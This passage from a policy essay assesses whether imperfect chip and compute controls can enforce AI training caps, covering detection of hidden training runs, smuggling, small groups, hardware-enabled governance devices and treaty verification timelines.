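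Electricity records could help inspectors find a hidden training run. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP over two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s and draw about 32 megawatts. A cheater could try to hide that load behind a large factory's meter, but only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power, and inspectors could visit all of them. Splitting the run into clusters of 16 chips would make the search much harder, but Parshall finds that in many scenarios roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes, would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster.

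This method needs honest data from the utilities, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. The method therefore suits a government policing companies on its own territory better than one checking a rival government.

Imperfect verification suffices for now to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Reducing the number of unregistered chips would help most, ideally through a full count of chips when the agreement begins. A faster response would also help by leaving less time to finish a run.

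### Stopping one secret run by a determined state

Controls on this use do badly on all five questions when the state has its own chip industry. A single run is enough to cause the harm, and no available penalty outweighs the gain in the state's view. A state laboratory can look for a flaw that unlocks every chip of a given design, though the state may not need such a flaw, since its own chips carry no foreign controls. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could already do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

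That leaves early detection. On the earlier figures, other states need about a 90% chance of stopping the run in time to deter it.

Monitoring the construction of data centres gives other governments more time to detect a hidden site. Suppose the site takes a year to build, the training run takes six months, and monitors have an independent 5% chance of noticing in each month. If they monitored only the run, they would have a 26% chance of noticing it. Monitoring construction as well would raise the chance of noticing either one to 60%, which is still well short of 90%.

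States could also hide a site underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site could in principle support runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Repairs are far easier in mines and tunnels, and builders can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. The study considers underwater sites much harder than the alternatives, so underground sites are the greater concern.

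Aarne and Petrie observe that nobody can publish a secretly trained model without revealing that the run took place. That discourages a company that wants to sell the model, but a state may want it only for its own military or intelligence services.

Hardware controls therefore fail at this task, because a state with its own chip industry doesn't depend on foreign chips and the available penalties won't deter it. A faster response would improve the odds most. Controls work better against a state without its own chip industry, which would have to smuggle or rent at least 18,000 H100-equivalents for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each large deal would be another chance for someone to notice.

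### Stopping small groups

Imperfect controls fail against small groups because these groups need so little compute. Eighteen H100-equivalents can fine-tune a model with 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, and a group that rented 200 would finish in about eight days. If enforcement had stopped 99% of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the remaining 6,600 would still have been enough for more than 360 groups with 18 each.

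Imperfect controls also fail on the remaining questions, because a single success can cause the harm and the work may be finished before anyone investigates. Aarne and Petrie write that the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to respond to pressure and sanctions. They expect gaming graphics cards to remain a source of small amounts of compute, partly because nobody could realistically recall the ones already sold.

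Grid monitoring might catch careless groups. A cluster of 16 H100s with its cooling uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Sacramento's utility has given police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, so a group that trained for months in a suburban house would stand out if its utility looked for such loads. A group that rents its chips would not stand out, because its electricity use is part of the cloud company's.

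More coverage, faster responses, heavier penalties or fewer chips would not change this conclusion at any realistic scale, so the useful controls are those on models and materials. Aarne and Petrie suggest reusing the hardware by putting the sealed checking device into machines that make DNA, where it could block the sequences of known dangerous pathogens.

### The verdicts together

In the table, "yes" always favours partial enforcement.

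| | Slowing a rival | Companies and domestic rules | Chip dealers | Cap between states | Secret run by a state | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows with the amount of compute | Yes | For reports, not for dangerous runs | Yes | Depends on the cap's purpose | No | No |
| Penalty reaches the violator and exceeds the gain | No | For reports, not yet for limits | For some dealers | Doubtful | No | No |
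| Detection likely before the gain is secure | Rarely | Yes, with power readings | Rarely | Yes for long runs at declared sites | No | No |
| Evasion has to be repeated for each chip | No | No | No | For seals, not for software | No | No |
| Compute needed is large compared with the leak | Yes | No, companies have legal chips | No | Yes at 10²⁷ FLOP, no at 10²⁵ | Only if the state lacks its own chips | No |
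| **Verdict** | Slows but doesn't stop | Enough for reporting, not for limits | Too weak for now | Enough for a high cap | Fails | Fails |
| **Deciding factor** | Harm grows with quantity | Size of the penalty | Low chance of punishment | Size of the cap | No penalty that matters, and chips of its own | Tiny amount of compute |
| **Most useful improvement** | Fewer chips in circulation | Heavier penalty | More coverage | Fewer unregistered chips | Faster response | None on chips; control models and materials |

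No use fully meets the criterion that evasion must be repeated for each chip, partly because government-grade locks built into chips don't exist yet. If they did, and each chip took real work to unlock, controls would work better against dealers, since a smuggled chip would be worth less to the buyer.

### How other authors sort the uses

According to Ansari, domestic regulation can rely on tools that exist or nearly exist, such as cloud companies' records, checks on customers' identity and programs that detect training. A treaty with many members needs tools that are mostly years away, such as meters inside chips. Ansari therefore agrees with the verdict on companies but is more pessimistic about agreements between states.

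Whether imperfect controls suffice depends on the size of the cap. Ansari asks what would give a treaty strong assurance, but satellites, chip counts and inspections can be enough for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a lower cap, pessimism about imperfect controls is justified. Better meters wouldn't solve the main problem there, because they can't detect hidden chips that have no meter.

Ansari also finds that industry self-regulation can use only tools a company would adopt without a legal mandate. By the five tests, it is the weakest arrangement for restraining a company because nobody imposes a penalty. It may still help a company that wants to prove something to its customers.

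Aarne and Petrie sort the uses of flexHEG devices by whether they go on selected chips or all new ones, and by whether they only report on a chip's work or also block it. They say that reporting alone can't restrain malicious groups. Blocking is more effective because the device would still block forbidden work on a smuggled chip. That would help against dealers and secret clusters of smuggled chips, but not against a state that makes its own chips.

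They also accept that a chip can't detect bad intentions. Searching a program for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about small groups than the five tests suggest. They argue that the developers with the most compute will have the most capable models and can use them to build defences before weaker groups catch up, so it is enough to govern those developers. That seems reasonable for software, where a company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes months to produce and distribute even once scientists have designed it.

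Chatham House predicts that export controls alone "will largely fail" even to slow Chinese AI, though it accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It recommends combining compute thresholds, identity checks on cloud customers and restrictions on what people can ask advanced models to do, an approach that still depends partly on controlling compute.

Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. He argues that AI is simply something distributed computing does. According to Ansari, Mueller thinks governing AI as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position.

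Rahman's estimates suggest when Mueller is right. They give the cost of the hardware needed for a run spread over clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule.

| Size of the run | Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

A hundred times as much compute costs about 2,400 times as much. The largest run is also inefficient, and Rahman estimates that its model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mueller's objection is therefore strong for small runs and weak for large ones, for now. It will get stronger as distributed training improves and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous run.

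### When a leaky control does harm

A weak control is dangerous when officials think it is a strong one. Suppose they believe there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret project, and their monitoring would find such a project 30% of the time. If the monitoring finds nothing, their estimate should fall only to about 15%. Officials who wrongly believe that the monitoring works 90% of the time would lower it to about 2%, and might cut the intelligence budget as a result.

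Relying on chip controls is riskiest where they fail. A government that counts them as protection against small groups may delay limits on the release of dangerous models, or checks on laboratory materials. With dealers, there are fewer other measures to displace, because location checks mostly give investigators leads they would otherwise lack.

CSIS asks whether controls embedded in chips can substitute for institutional enforcement. They can't for smuggling, because a government that funded them by cutting investigators could flag more cases but prosecute fewer.

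Ansari warns against the related mistake of passing laws that depend on devices nobody has built yet. Companies can't comply with such laws and regulators can't enforce them, so the laws lose credibility. Ansari advises funding the research first.

Partial coverage can mislead in the same way. Older chips would stay in use for years after flexHEG devices arrived, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also notes. A minister could therefore truthfully announce that every new chip is secure even though most of the chips a violator wants are not.

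### When it buys time

An imperfect control is worth having as a stopgap if something better will be ready before the delay ends. By the earlier estimates, halving a violator's chips delays a given capability by four to eight months. That is long enough to repair a known set of software flaws, start checking the identity of cloud customers, or begin registering chips. Ansari wants governments to start registering chips now, before the more ambitious devices are ready. Inspectors would then have fewer chips to search for if there is ever a treaty.

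Secure hardware takes much longer. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, recommends starting with software checks, then adding tamper-evident hardware backed by inspections, then moving to tamper-proof hardware. It estimates that, with generous funding and help from chipmakers, tamper-evident devices could be in wide use between 2029 and 2033, and tamper-proof ones between 2032 and 2037. These are estimates of what is feasible, not forecasts. Of the delays estimated earlier, only the 27-to-50-month delay from a 99% cut in a violator's chips comes close to covering even the tamper-evident stage.

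Ansari thinks governments' leverage over chipmaking could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

According to the forum post, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in late 2024, but progress has since stalled and no project is active. The post gives a 15% chance that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty involving hardware checks by 2030, and about 30% if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029. Its author says these numbers are mostly intuition, but it makes sense that two rivals would be more willing to sign if they could examine a working device first.
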